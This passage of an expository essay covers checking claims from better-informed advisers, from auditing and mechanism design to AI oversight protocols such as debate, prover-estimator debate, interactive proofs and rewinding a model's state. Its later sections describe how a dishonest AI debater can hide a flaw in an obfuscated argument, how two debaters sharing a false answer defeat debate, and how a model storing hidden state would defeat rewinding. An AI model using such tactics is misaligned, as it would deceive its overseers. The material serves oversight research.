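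Products are again harder than sums. Azar and Micali prove that if the adviser reports a product once and the receiver then pays him, she can't be sure of an exact answer unless she checks every number herself.

But one extra question lets her get as close to the true answer as she likes with a single check. The method works because any continuous function can be built from sums. For example,

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

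The adviser first reports the product of x and y. The receiver then asks him for either x + y or x − y, chosen at random, and checks either x or y. The check gives him a reason to report the sum or difference correctly, and that value gives him a reason to report the right product.

The answer is only approximate, because the expert may misreport the intermediate value slightly to match a wrong product. To keep this distortion small, the receiver must make the reward for the intermediate value much larger than the reward for the product. In Azar and Micali's proof, the ratio between the two rewards grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of inputs, so the receiver makes fewer checks but has to put far more money at stake.

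## How often must claims be checked, and must the receiver commit in advance?

A receiver who checks only some claims relies on the adviser's fear of getting caught. Suppose a lie earns him V more than honesty if she misses it, and L less than honesty if she detects it. If she detects it with probability p, lying gains him (1 − p)V − pL on average. Honesty is at least as good for him when

p ≥ V/(V + L).

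Suppose a builder could pad a bill by $1,000 but would lose $9,000 of future business if his client found out. He stays honest if she would find out at least 10% of the time. The insurance client who adds an invented $5,000 item to a true list worth $45,000 faces the same ratio of gain to loss, so under Carroll and Egorov's rule the insurer investigates that item 10% of the time.

### One lie or many

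If exactly one of n claims is false and the receiver checks k of them at random, she finds it with probability k/n, so the number of checks needed for a given chance of detection grows in proportion to n. If a fixed share of the claims is false, the number needed hardly depends on n once n is large. If 5% are false, each check misses with probability 0.95. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, whether the set contains a hundred thousand claims or a billion.

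| What a caught liar loses (L) | Detection probability needed | Checks if 1 claim in 1,000 is false | Checks if 5% of a very large set are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99V | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 9V | 10% | 100 | 3 |
| V | 50% | 500 | 14 |
| V/9 | 90% | 900 | 45 |

(In the last column, V is what he gains from all his lies together.)

Random checks are good at showing that a body of claims is mostly true, but much worse at protecting a receiver whose decision depends on a single claim. An adviser who understands this will tell one valuable lie instead of fifty small ones.

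The receiver must check more when the expert gains more from lying, unless the penalty grows with the gain. Suppose the penalty L is nine times V, the gain from an undetected lie, so that 100 checks out of 1,000 are enough. If the gain becomes ten times as large and the penalty stays the same, she needs 527. Often she can't raise the penalty, because the most she can do is refuse to pay him. L is then only what he would have earned by being honest, and if that is nothing, she has to be certain of catching him.

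A receiver who can impose any penalty she likes hardly needs to check claims at all. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) treats this as one extreme and checking everyone as the other, with a larger threatened penalty needed as audits become less likely.

A heavier penalty allows fewer checks, but honest advisers can lose slightly more from it if checks sometimes go wrong. Suppose each check of a true claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making it look false. With 100 checks and a penalty of 9V, an honest adviser is penalized 9.5% of the time and loses 0.86V on average. With 10 checks and a penalty of 99V, he is penalized 1% of the time and loses 0.99V on average.

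The receiver also needs rough estimates of V and L. According to *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), effective auditing usually requires either extensive knowledge of the people audited or the power to punish them severely. Severe penalties leave room for error in these estimates. If she thinks L is 99V and makes 100 checks instead of 10, she still deters him even if the lie is worth 11 times what she thought.

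### When each check costs money

Townsend began the study of costly checks in 1979 with a model that has one informed party and allows payments between the two sides. For example, a lender who can't see a firm's profits without paying an auditor asks for a fixed repayment and sends the auditor only when the firm says it can't pay. The firm gains nothing by inventing a bad year, because the audit would reveal its profits and the lender would take what it owes. When the firm does pay, the lender doesn't need to know its profits, because the repayment is the same however large they are.

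Many receivers can't use payments in this way. A dean with one new post to give to a department, for example, does not sell it to the highest bidder. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) asked how she should allocate the post if every department wants it, each department alone knows how valuable it would be there, and she can learn the truth at a cost.

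Suppose there are two departments, A and B, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.125:

| The dean's rule | How often she checks | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | never | 0.500 |
| Check the higher claim every time | 100% | 0.542 |
| Give A the post unless B claims more than 0.125, then check the higher claim | 88% | 0.557 |
| Give A the post unless B claims more than 0.5, then check the higher claim | 50% | 0.583 |

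If she knew both values for free, she would average 0.667.

The last two rules favor A, and neither department can gain by lying under them. When B's claim is low, A gets the post whatever it says, so the dean has no reason to check A. B can get the post only by passing a check, so exaggerating doesn't help B.

Suppose B claims exactly v*. Giving A the post unchecked is worth A's average value, while checking the higher claim is worth the average of the larger of v* and A's value, minus the cost of the check. The best threshold v* makes these equal, so in this example it is the square root of twice the cost. At a cost of 0.02 the threshold falls to 0.2 and she checks 80% of the time, while at 0.5 or more she never checks.

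Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that with any number of departments, the best rule either has this form or randomizes among rules that do. A department is more likely to be the favored one if it is expensive to check, if its value tends to be high, or if there is little uncertainty about its value.

### When the penalty is limited

The dean can refuse the post to a department that fails its check, but some receivers learn the truth only after they have handed over the prize. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) give the example of a development agency that awards a grant and reviews the winner's work later. The agency can then try to recover the money or bar the winner from future grants. Suppose a winner who lied loses half the value of the grant through these measures.

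If the agency picks the highest claim, every applicant will claim the maximum. A weak applicant has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it risks little by exaggerating. Once weak applicants exaggerate, stronger ones have to do the same, and the agency ends up choosing at random even though it will certainly discover the lie.

The selection rule has to let weak applicants win fairly often to keep them honest. A liar who wins keeps half the prize, so an honest applicant's chance of winning must be at least half the chance they would get by making any other claim. If applicants' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then under the best rule they report only whether their value is above 0.59, and those above it are exactly twice as likely to win as those below. The winner's average value is then 0.59, compared with 0.5 under random choice.

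Beyond a small number, more applicants don't help the agency. If it can take back half the prize, it does no better with more than two applicants, because the limited penalty is what holds it back, not a shortage of good applicants. If it could take back 90% of the prize, the winner would average 0.76, and a seventh applicant would add nothing. With only a few applicants, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that the best rule may instead pick the highest claim but limit how high or low a claim can be.

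The same mathematics applies to a court that returns the whole grant half the time and to a review that reveals the truth half the time.

### When checks miss lies

If checks detect only half of the false claims examined, a receiver who needed 100 checks will need 200. The adviser may also be able to tell in advance which lies are worth the risk.

An adviser whose aims are close to the homeowner's is easy to deter. If the roofer wants her to replace 4 percentage points more of the roof than the damage requires, an undetected exaggeration saves him a loss of 0.0016 in the squared-loss model. If she responds to a detected lie by replacing either nothing or the whole roof, whichever is further from his claim, he loses about 0.25 or more. The deterrence condition then requires her to detect only about 0.6% of lies, and full honesty is an equilibrium if she detects 1%. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies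 and consequences*, shows more generally that an adviser with partly shared aims may reveal everything even when the receiver detects fewer than half of his lies.

The homeowner's response is extreme, though. If she catches the roofer claiming 45% instead of 41%, she has to conclude that the whole roof is ruined. If she made a more sensible guess, the roofer would have less to lose from being caught.

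Dziuda and Salas (2018) studied advisers who always want a higher estimate. Suppose a job applicant's productivity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he has to state a number. If he lies, the employer has a 50% chance of detecting the lie, but she doesn't learn the true number. In one equilibrium, applicants below 0.4 lie and claim something between 0.6 and 1, and they are paid 0.2 if detected. Those between 0.4 and 0.6 tell the truth, and she believes them. Those above 0.6 also tell the truth, but she pays them only 0.6 because she can't distinguish them from undetected liars.

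The employer's average squared error is 0.059, compared with 0.083 with no information. If she detected 90% of lies, only the weakest 15% of applicants would lie, and her error would be 0.011. The strongest applicants always lose something, because she can't tell them apart from liars she has missed.

Better detection may bring no benefit if the adviser can commit to a reporting rule. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* finds that such an adviser lies more as detection improves. In the earlier prosecutor example, 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if guilt is more likely than not. Without lie detection, the prosecutor accuses all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. If the judge detects 40% of false accusations, the prosecutor accuses five in seven of the innocent, and three in seven are still accused without the lie being detected. The judge gains only if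 she detects more than four in seven false accusations, because the prosecutor is then already accusing everyone and cannot lie more.

The benefits of checking can also grow gradually. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, find the receiver's profit-maximizing rules when her tests are imperfect. As the tests improve, these rules change continuously from those she would use without tests to those that give her the whole gain from trade.

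### Why a receiver may skip her checks

Deterrence works only if the adviser believes that the receiver will check. Suppose an inspection costs a homeowner $300, and accepting a padded quote costs her $6,000. The roofer gains $3,000 if she accepts a padded quote and loses $9,000 in business if an inspector exposes it. By the deterrence condition, she should inspect a quarter of all quotes. This would cost her $75 per quote on average, and every quote would be honest.

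But if every quote is honest, each inspection wastes $300, so she would rather not inspect. Once roofers realize this, they pad their quotes. If they all did, she would want to inspect every quote, and padding would no longer be profitable.

Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for roofers to pad some quotes and for her to inspect some. Roofers pad 5% of quotes, so an inspection is worth 5% of $6,000, or $300, which is exactly what it costs. She inspects a quarter of the quotes, which leaves roofers indifferent between padding and honesty. Her average loss is $300 per quote, four times what it would be if she could commit.

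In this equilibrium, harsher penalties do not reduce lying. If getting caught cost the roofer $97,000, she would inspect only 3% of quotes, but he would still pad 5% of them, and she would still lose $300. With commitment, the same penalty would reduce her cost to $9. Cheaper inspections help her with or without commitment. At $30 each, the roofer would pad only 0.5% of quotes even if she couldn't commit.

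The dean has the same difficulty. The departments are honest in equilibrium, so each check confirms what she already believes. She must also stand by decisions she knows are wrong, as when A claims 0.1, B claims 0.4, and A gets the post. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) models both kinds of commitment. The principal pays for checks although he never finds a lie, and he departs from the decision he would otherwise prefer to save on checking.

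The homeowner might solve her problem by paying an inspection firm in advance to examine a random quarter of her quotes, because she would then save nothing by skipping an inspection.

Some lying has to remain if the receiver decides each time whether to pay for a check. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), the adviser wants the receiver to take a high action, and she can pay to learn whether his claim is true. In the receiver's best equilibrium, advisers with the best news report it precisely, those with the worst news imitate them, and she inspects these claims at random. Advisers with middling news make a vague claim that she never inspects.

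The receiver gains more from learning only whether a claim is true than from learning the exact facts. If a check reveals the facts, she will treat a caught liar as if he had told the truth, so L is zero. If it reveals only that he lied, she has to guess the facts, and an adviser with moderate or good news suffers because she may think his news is bad.

### When the adviser holds the evidence

Commitment matters much less when the adviser can show his evidence for free. In the earlier example, 90% of job applicants have an exact test result, and the rest can't prove that they have none. In equilibrium, the employer pays silent applicants 0.24, and applicants with results below 0.24 hide them.

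She might hope to do better by promising a lower wage for silence, so that more applicants show their results:

| Wage promised to silent applicants | Employer's average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.24 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.046 |

The best wage for the employer to promise applicants who show no results is the 0.24 she would pay them without a promise. If she lowered it slightly, the additional applicants who showed their results would have productivity of almost exactly 0.24, which she was already paying them. She would gain practically nothing from their disclosure and would underpay the untested applicants by more than before.

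Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, prove that this holds much more widely. Under certain conditions, the outcome is the same whether the receiver chooses the adviser's reward after seeing his evidence or commits to a reward policy in advance. The proof requires that the adviser always wants a higher reward, whatever he knows, and that the receiver can choose any reward on a continuous scale. For any belief she might hold, one reward must be best for her, and she must do steadily worse as she moves away from it. The proof also requires that the adviser tells the whole truth when he has nothing to gain by hiding part of it, and that the receiver takes unexpected evidence at face value. Osun and Ozbay later tested the prediction in an experiment.

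An example from Ben-Porath and colleagues shows how much the receiver's goal matters. Types are numbered from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001 and can't prove anything. Each of the others has probability 1/1001 and can prove its number or stay silent. The receiver names a number, and the adviser wants it to be as high as possible.

First suppose the receiver gains 1 if she names the exact type and nothing otherwise. When she hears nothing, type 1,000 is the most likely, so she names 1,000. Every type therefore stays silent, and she is right with probability 2/1001. If she could commit to answering silence with 0, everyone who could prove a number would do so, and she would be right with probability 999/1001.

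Now suppose she wants to minimize her squared error. If she answered silence with 0, she would be off by 1,000 whenever she met type 1,000, and her average squared error would be 1,998. Answering with 1 is better and still gives type 2 and above a reason to show their evidence. Type 1 may now stay silent, but she names the right number for him anyway. She can keep raising her answer in this way until it equals the average of the silent types. That happens when types 1 to 61 are silent along with type 1,000, since

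(1 + 2 + … + 61 + 2 × 1,000)/63 ≈ 61.8.

Her error is then about 1,835. This is also the answer that she would give without commitment, so a promise can't improve on it.

### When commitment adds nothing

A 2025 working paper by Ben-Porath and colleagues gives a shared explanation for results of this kind. Under the best rule the receiver could commit to, the adviser may have several replies that are equally good for him. If the receiver does equally well whichever he chooses, then some equilibrium without commitment gives her the same payoff as that rule.

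This condition holds under squared loss, because each type with evidence strictly prefers the choice it makes between showing and hiding it. It fails when only an exact guess counts. The receiver then does slightly better by answering silence with 1,000 one time in a thousand, and with 0 otherwise, than by always answering 0. Type 1 gets 1 on average whether he shows his evidence or hides it, so he is indifferent. The receiver is worse off if he hides it, because she then never names the right number.

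It fails for the homeowner too. When she inspects exactly a quarter of the quotes, roofers are indifferent between honesty and padding, but she is much better off if they are honest.

The condition always holds when the receiver can only accept or reject, checks are free, and no adviser is indifferent between acceptance and rejection. All of an adviser's best replies give him the same, highest possible chance of acceptance, so the receiver's decisions don't depend on which one he chooses. This covers Glazer and Rubinstein's employer, who tests one of a programmer's two skills at no cost.

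Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that commitment is also unnecessary in a class of problems where several advisers hold the evidence themselves. Suppose departments A and B can each prove their value to the dean 90% of the time. The dean can again favor A, giving it the post unless B proves a value above 0.24, in which case the post goes to the department with the higher proven value. This resembles the rule for costly checks, but she would follow it without any promise, because a silent department is worth 0.24 on average and she has no costly checks to carry out.

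*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) finds that a weaker condition is also sufficient when the adviser has finitely many strategies. The condition is that the receiver's best attainable payoff does not jump when she changes the optimal rule slightly. The homeowner's payoff does jump, because every roofer starts padding if she inspects slightly fewer than a quarter of the quotes.

Hancart also shows that the receiver may still need to commit when evidence is free. Suppose an official can give a project low, medium or high funding. Some managers have a good project and no evidence. Others can prove that their project has a flaw, and they value medium funding at 70% of high funding and low funding at nothing. Once a manager proves the flaw, the official wants to give the project low funding, so no manager reveals it. If she could commit, she would promise medium funding for a disclosed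 flaw, and give silent managers high funding 70% of the time and low funding otherwise. Managers with a flawed project would then be willing to disclose it. If 40% of projects are good, commitment raises her average payoff from 1.54 to 1.58. She has to commit in advance because she no longer benefits from being lenient once a manager has disclosed the flaw.

The theoretical result that commitment adds nothing means only that some equilibrium is as good for the receiver as the best promise she could make. A credible promise to reject silent applicants would still help the employer who pays a fixed wage of 2.5, because it would rule out the equilibrium in which she hires everyone without proof.

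A limited set of actions causes a further problem for the theory of Hart and colleagues. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives the example of a regulator who must approve or reject a new aircraft design. Half of all designs are bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of the fault in two thirds of those cases. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if the design has at least a two-thirds chance of being good.

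If manufacturers disclosed every known fault, three quarters of those who reported none would have a good design, and the regulator would approve them. Manufacturers would then hide their faults, that share would fall to one half, and the regulator would reject everything. Once it rejects everything, a manufacturer has nothing to gain by hiding a fault. Hart and colleagues assume that the manufacturer would then tell the truth, but this would start the cycle again, so no equilibrium satisfies their assumptions. In the equilibria that exist, manufacturers hide at least a quarter of the known faults and the regulator rejects every design, including the good ones.

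A promise alone doesn't help this regulator, because any chance of approval would lead every manufacturer to hide its faults. It could help if combined with a reward for disclosure. Suppose a manufacturer that reports a fault receives something worth 30% of an approval, without reducing the regulator's payoff. If the regulator can commit to approving 30% of designs with no reported fault, manufacturers are willing to report every known fault, and the regulator gains 0.05 per design on average. Without commitment, the regulator still gains nothing, because manufacturers hide just enough faults that it would only break even on average by approving these designs.

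## How few checks suffice for an argument the receiver could not follow?

An adviser that knows far more than the receiver may give her a correct argument that she can't repeat or even follow. She learns little from spot checks of such an argument, especially if one false step ruins the whole thing. She can do much better if a second adviser disagrees with the first and shows her where to look.

### What a rival adviser adds

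The homeowner who couldn't tell which way her roofer was biased learned the exact damage only half the time. She always learns it if she consults both a roofer who profits from big jobs and one who works for an insurer. The first proves any damage above one half, and the second proves any damage below it. She doesn't need to know which roofer is which, or to be suspicious when one stays silent.

According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that a receiver whose reasoning is limited can still learn the truth if her advisers have conflicting interests and can prove any true fact. She would have to draw the right conclusion from what a single adviser leaves out, but when two advisers have conflicting interests, one wants to show whatever the other wants to hide.

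Much weaker evidence can also be enough when the experts are rivals. In an example based on Lipman and Seppi (1995), a judge has to decide how much damage a defendant caused. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high figure and the defendant's lawyer wants a low one. Both know the truth, but only the defendant's lawyer has evidence. For every false figure, she has a document proving that the damage was not exactly that amount, but she can show the judge only one.

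By itself, such a document is almost useless, since proof that the damage was not exactly $500,000 leaves every other figure possible. But suppose the plaintiff's lawyer first names a figure, and the defendant's lawyer then shows one document and names her own figure. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the document disproves it, in which case he accepts the defendant's.

If the true damage is $300,000 and the plaintiff's lawyer claims $500,000, the opposing lawyer refutes the claim and names zero, so the plaintiff gets nothing. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims $300,000, no document can refute him. He therefore tells the truth, and the judge learns the exact figure. The judge doesn't have to know what the lawyers want or what range of damages is possible.

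The defendant's lawyer must be able and willing to refute every false figure. If the two lawyers had secretly agreed to share a large award, she would not challenge a false figure.

A second adviser can even reduce disclosure if he has a veto. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two teammates can prove their abilities only through a joint report that either can block. Suppose each ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an employer pays each teammate her estimate of his ability. In one equilibrium, they release the report only if both abilities are above 0.38, which happens 38% of the time. If each could prove his own ability alone, unraveling would reveal both abilities.

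### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The mathematics comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, but the systems argue as the two lawyers do. One makes a claim, and the other has to find something in it that the judge can see is false.

A rival is most useful when a single error invalidates the whole argument. A random check would almost certainly miss one false step in a long argument, but if a rival points to that step, one check is enough.

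The rival can find the step even in a very long calculation. Suppose two systems perform the same calculation with a million steps and report different results. They compare their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these differ, the systems first diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged in the second. They keep halving the disputed part in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

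Arguments in words can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the programmer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

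Irving and his coauthors proved that a judge with limited time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation built from s simple logical operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate transcript, or about 33 bits for a billion operations.

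The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. A later version, *doubly-efficient debate* (2024), works when their computing power is limited, but the side making the claim has to write out the entire argument in a form a human could judge. The debaters can no longer fill in only the disputed part. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

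Debate also assumes that one side will argue for the truth and that the two systems are equally capable. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that both assumptions may be unrealistic. The original proposal relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If both systems gain from the same false answer, or if the liar is much more capable than its opponent, the judge may never hear the objection she needs.

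### When neither side can find the flaw

An honest rival may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an *obfuscated argument* as one with a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had come up unplanned in debate experiments.

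Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a simple question into 100 claims that are each too hard to settle, and at least one is false. Its opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, so it knows that one of the claims must be false, but it can't show which one. It can't win by saying only that there is an error, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes who has to find the error. One system, Alice, breaks her conclusion into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

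Suppose Bob thinks exactly one of Alice's 100 claims is false but has no idea which. He can give each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which one is false either, she can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate of his. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

The drawback is that Alice may lose with a sound argument. Suppose all 100 claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can still rate each claim as 99% likely to be true, which allows for one to be false and her conclusion to fail. Alice knows that he is wrong, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she can't point to a serious error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the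 judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the error, and they co-authored the corrected version from July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 fail. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing her.

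If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false entry could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of catching it falls to one in 50. Under the new rules, she also loses if he shows that her claim is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments but fails if a single one changes.

Each paper's claims may rest on further claims, so the debate can go through several levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of five levels, each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. About 3,100 attempts give him a 95% chance of reaching one. Checking everything would take far longer, since 99 claims at each of five levels lead to about 9.5 billion endpoints.

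In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. The 2025 protocol protects against dishonest arguments only on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer human judgments if it treats those judgments as a black box, so a protocol that needs substantially fewer would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

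Bob now only needs to sample Alice's claims with the right probabilities, even if he doesn't know where her argument is wrong. The receiver might be able to do this sampling herself.

### Proofs without a rival

An *interactive proof* has only one adviser, the *prover*, whom the receiver does not trust. The receiver, called the *verifier*, has much less computing power than the prover but can choose her questions at random. They exchange messages, and she then accepts or rejects his claim. The proof is *complete* if an honest prover can convince her of a true claim, and *sound* if any prover has at most a small probability of convincing her of a false one.

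Freivalds' check of matrix multiplication shows why random questions are powerful. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead makes a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr in about three million steps, and accepts the claim if they are equal.

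If C is correct, the two results are always equal. If even one of its million entries is wrong, they differ at least half the time. This is because a digit in r multiplies the wrong entry, and changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, so at most one of the two values can make them equal. A wrong table passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists at most one time in a million.

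If the verifier had checked one random entry of C, she would have found a single error only once in a million tries. Multiplying by r mixes the entries, so one error changes the result of at least half of all possible tests. A chain of reasoning that a single false step would invalidate becomes easy to check if the verifier can spread the effect of an error across many possible tests in this way.

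Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers. In later interactive proofs, the prover needs only a realistic amount of time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question.

But these proofs need an exact mathematical description of every step. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model writing a long legal contract, where a passage is correct if a human expert would approve it. Nobody has a formula for the expert's approval, so the verifier can't combine the answers algebraically and can only ask the expert about particular passages. Computer scientists call a black box like this expert an *oracle*, and they say that a proof *relativizes* if it works with any oracle, which is true of debate but not of Shamir's result.

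Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof can work for every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if the expert would approve all of them. If her approvals follow no pattern, a verifier cannot infer her answer about one passage from her answers about the other 9,999. A verifier who asks about 100 passages misses a single bad one 99% of the time, and no conversation with the prover can change this.

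### When the result survives some wrong answers

This impossibility result relies on computations in which every answer matters. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *ε-robust* computations, whose result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover defending a false result then has to give false answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions. Each random check finds a false answer with probability above ε, so the verifier needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is.

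She also has to make sure that the prover's answers are fixed in advance and really lead to his result. The most efficient version for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. He sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. Changing any entry would change the fingerprint.
3. He gives her a short cryptographic proof that he has a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation reaches the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
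4. She picks 2/ε entries at random, and he reveals them.
5. She puts those questions to the oracle herself and rejects the result if any answer differs.

Without the fingerprint, the prover could wait to see which entries the receiver picked and give correct answers only for those. Without the proof in step 3, he could list true answers that have nothing to do with his result. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that her checks miss all of them is at most 14%, and she can reduce it by repeating the procedure.

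The fingerprint and the short proof are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against any prover, but the verifier has to do more work. If some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, she also has to ask the oracle more questions.

One question is enough if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover who changes one answer has to use a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the verifier must then be able to look up values at artificial points between the real entries, and an expert who judges contracts has no answers at those points.

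### Rewinding the adviser

A verifier doesn't need the fingerprint if she controls the computer that runs the prover. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves a copy of the AI model's state after it has worked out its answers, asks one question, and restores the saved state before asking the next. Unlike a human witness's memory, the restored state has no record of the earlier questions, so the model can't adjust its answers to them.

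This method is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It needs no cryptographic assumptions, some of which recent AI-discovered results have put in doubt. But it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that uses only six bright pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its outputs matched a proposed digit. The researchers increased the number of sets from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million.

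Typically, about 31% of the answers could change without affecting the result. To keep the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions. The number hardly depended on the size of the computation, at 76 for 256 sets and 80 for 67 million. Verification became faster than the full computation at about seven million sets, and at the largest size it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

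The experiment shows how few checks the verifier needs, but this task didn't really need a prover. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority herself by showing the classifier about as many random sets. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the classifier's answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The researchers selected 50 images for which the smallest computation was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is.

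### Which advice is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, so a result that changes whenever a few of their answers do is not very meaningful. Some conclusions have this property already, such as one that two thirds of a large literature supports. Many others depend on every part being right:

| What the adviser claims | Fewest false answers that could hide a false conclusion | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
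|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable | 1 of 1,000 | 950 |
| The same, with five experts voting on each passage | 3 of 5,000 | about 3,160 |
| Most of 1,000 studies support a conclusion, because 501 do | 1 of 501 | 476 |
| Most of 1,000 studies support a conclusion, because 667 do | 167 of 667 | 11 |

(The second row assumes that all five experts would reject a bad passage.)

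Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Five votes on each passage protect the result against occasional mistakes by the experts, but the second row of the table shows that a dishonest adviser only has to misreport three votes on the one bad passage. Those three votes are a smaller share of all the answers than one misreported answer would be with a single vote per passage. Redundancy would help more if each passage affected many different questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a theory.

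Some arguments are fragile in only one place. Suppose a conclusion requires a genuine certificate and support from most of 1,000 studies, and the adviser says that 667 support it. The argument isn't robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because one false answer about the certificate could overturn it. But the receiver can check the certificate first and then 11 of the 667 studies at random. Li and colleagues' protocol allows for such cases because Bob can check some claims with a higher probability than others.

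Fragile arguments are easier to check if every step is explicit. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, but a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and an interactive proof can spread the effect of an error so that a few checks are likely to find it. The hardest arguments to check are fragile ones that rely on human judgment, such as the claim that every passage of a contract is acceptable. For these, the receiver needs either many checks or a rival expert who can find the flaw.

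All these single-prover methods also assume that the receiver knows which computation she wants done and lacks only the time to do it. If she asks an AI system to solve a problem that nobody knows how to approach, she cannot specify the computation. Chen and colleagues list this case among their open questions.

### When the human checker makes mistakes

The theories of debate and robust computation usually treat human judgments as correct by definition. At best, they guarantee the conclusion the human would reach if she could answer every question. A robust conclusion stays the same if she makes a few mistakes, but it can be wrong if she makes the same mistake throughout.

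Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who may carry out a check incorrectly. Suppose a correct check would expose a false claim with probability h, and she performs each check correctly with probability c. If her mistakes never expose a false claim, it fails each check with probability ch, so it passes n checks with probability

(1 − ch)ⁿ.

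In the protocol, the receiver decides in advance how small the chance of accepting a false claim must be before she accepts, and she rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The adviser can't raise that chance above her limit, however it adapts its answers. A true claim is safe from rejection if the adviser answers every question adequately and she makes no mistakes. Each extra check is another opportunity for an inadequate answer or a mistake, so the guarantee for true claims weakens as she adds checks.

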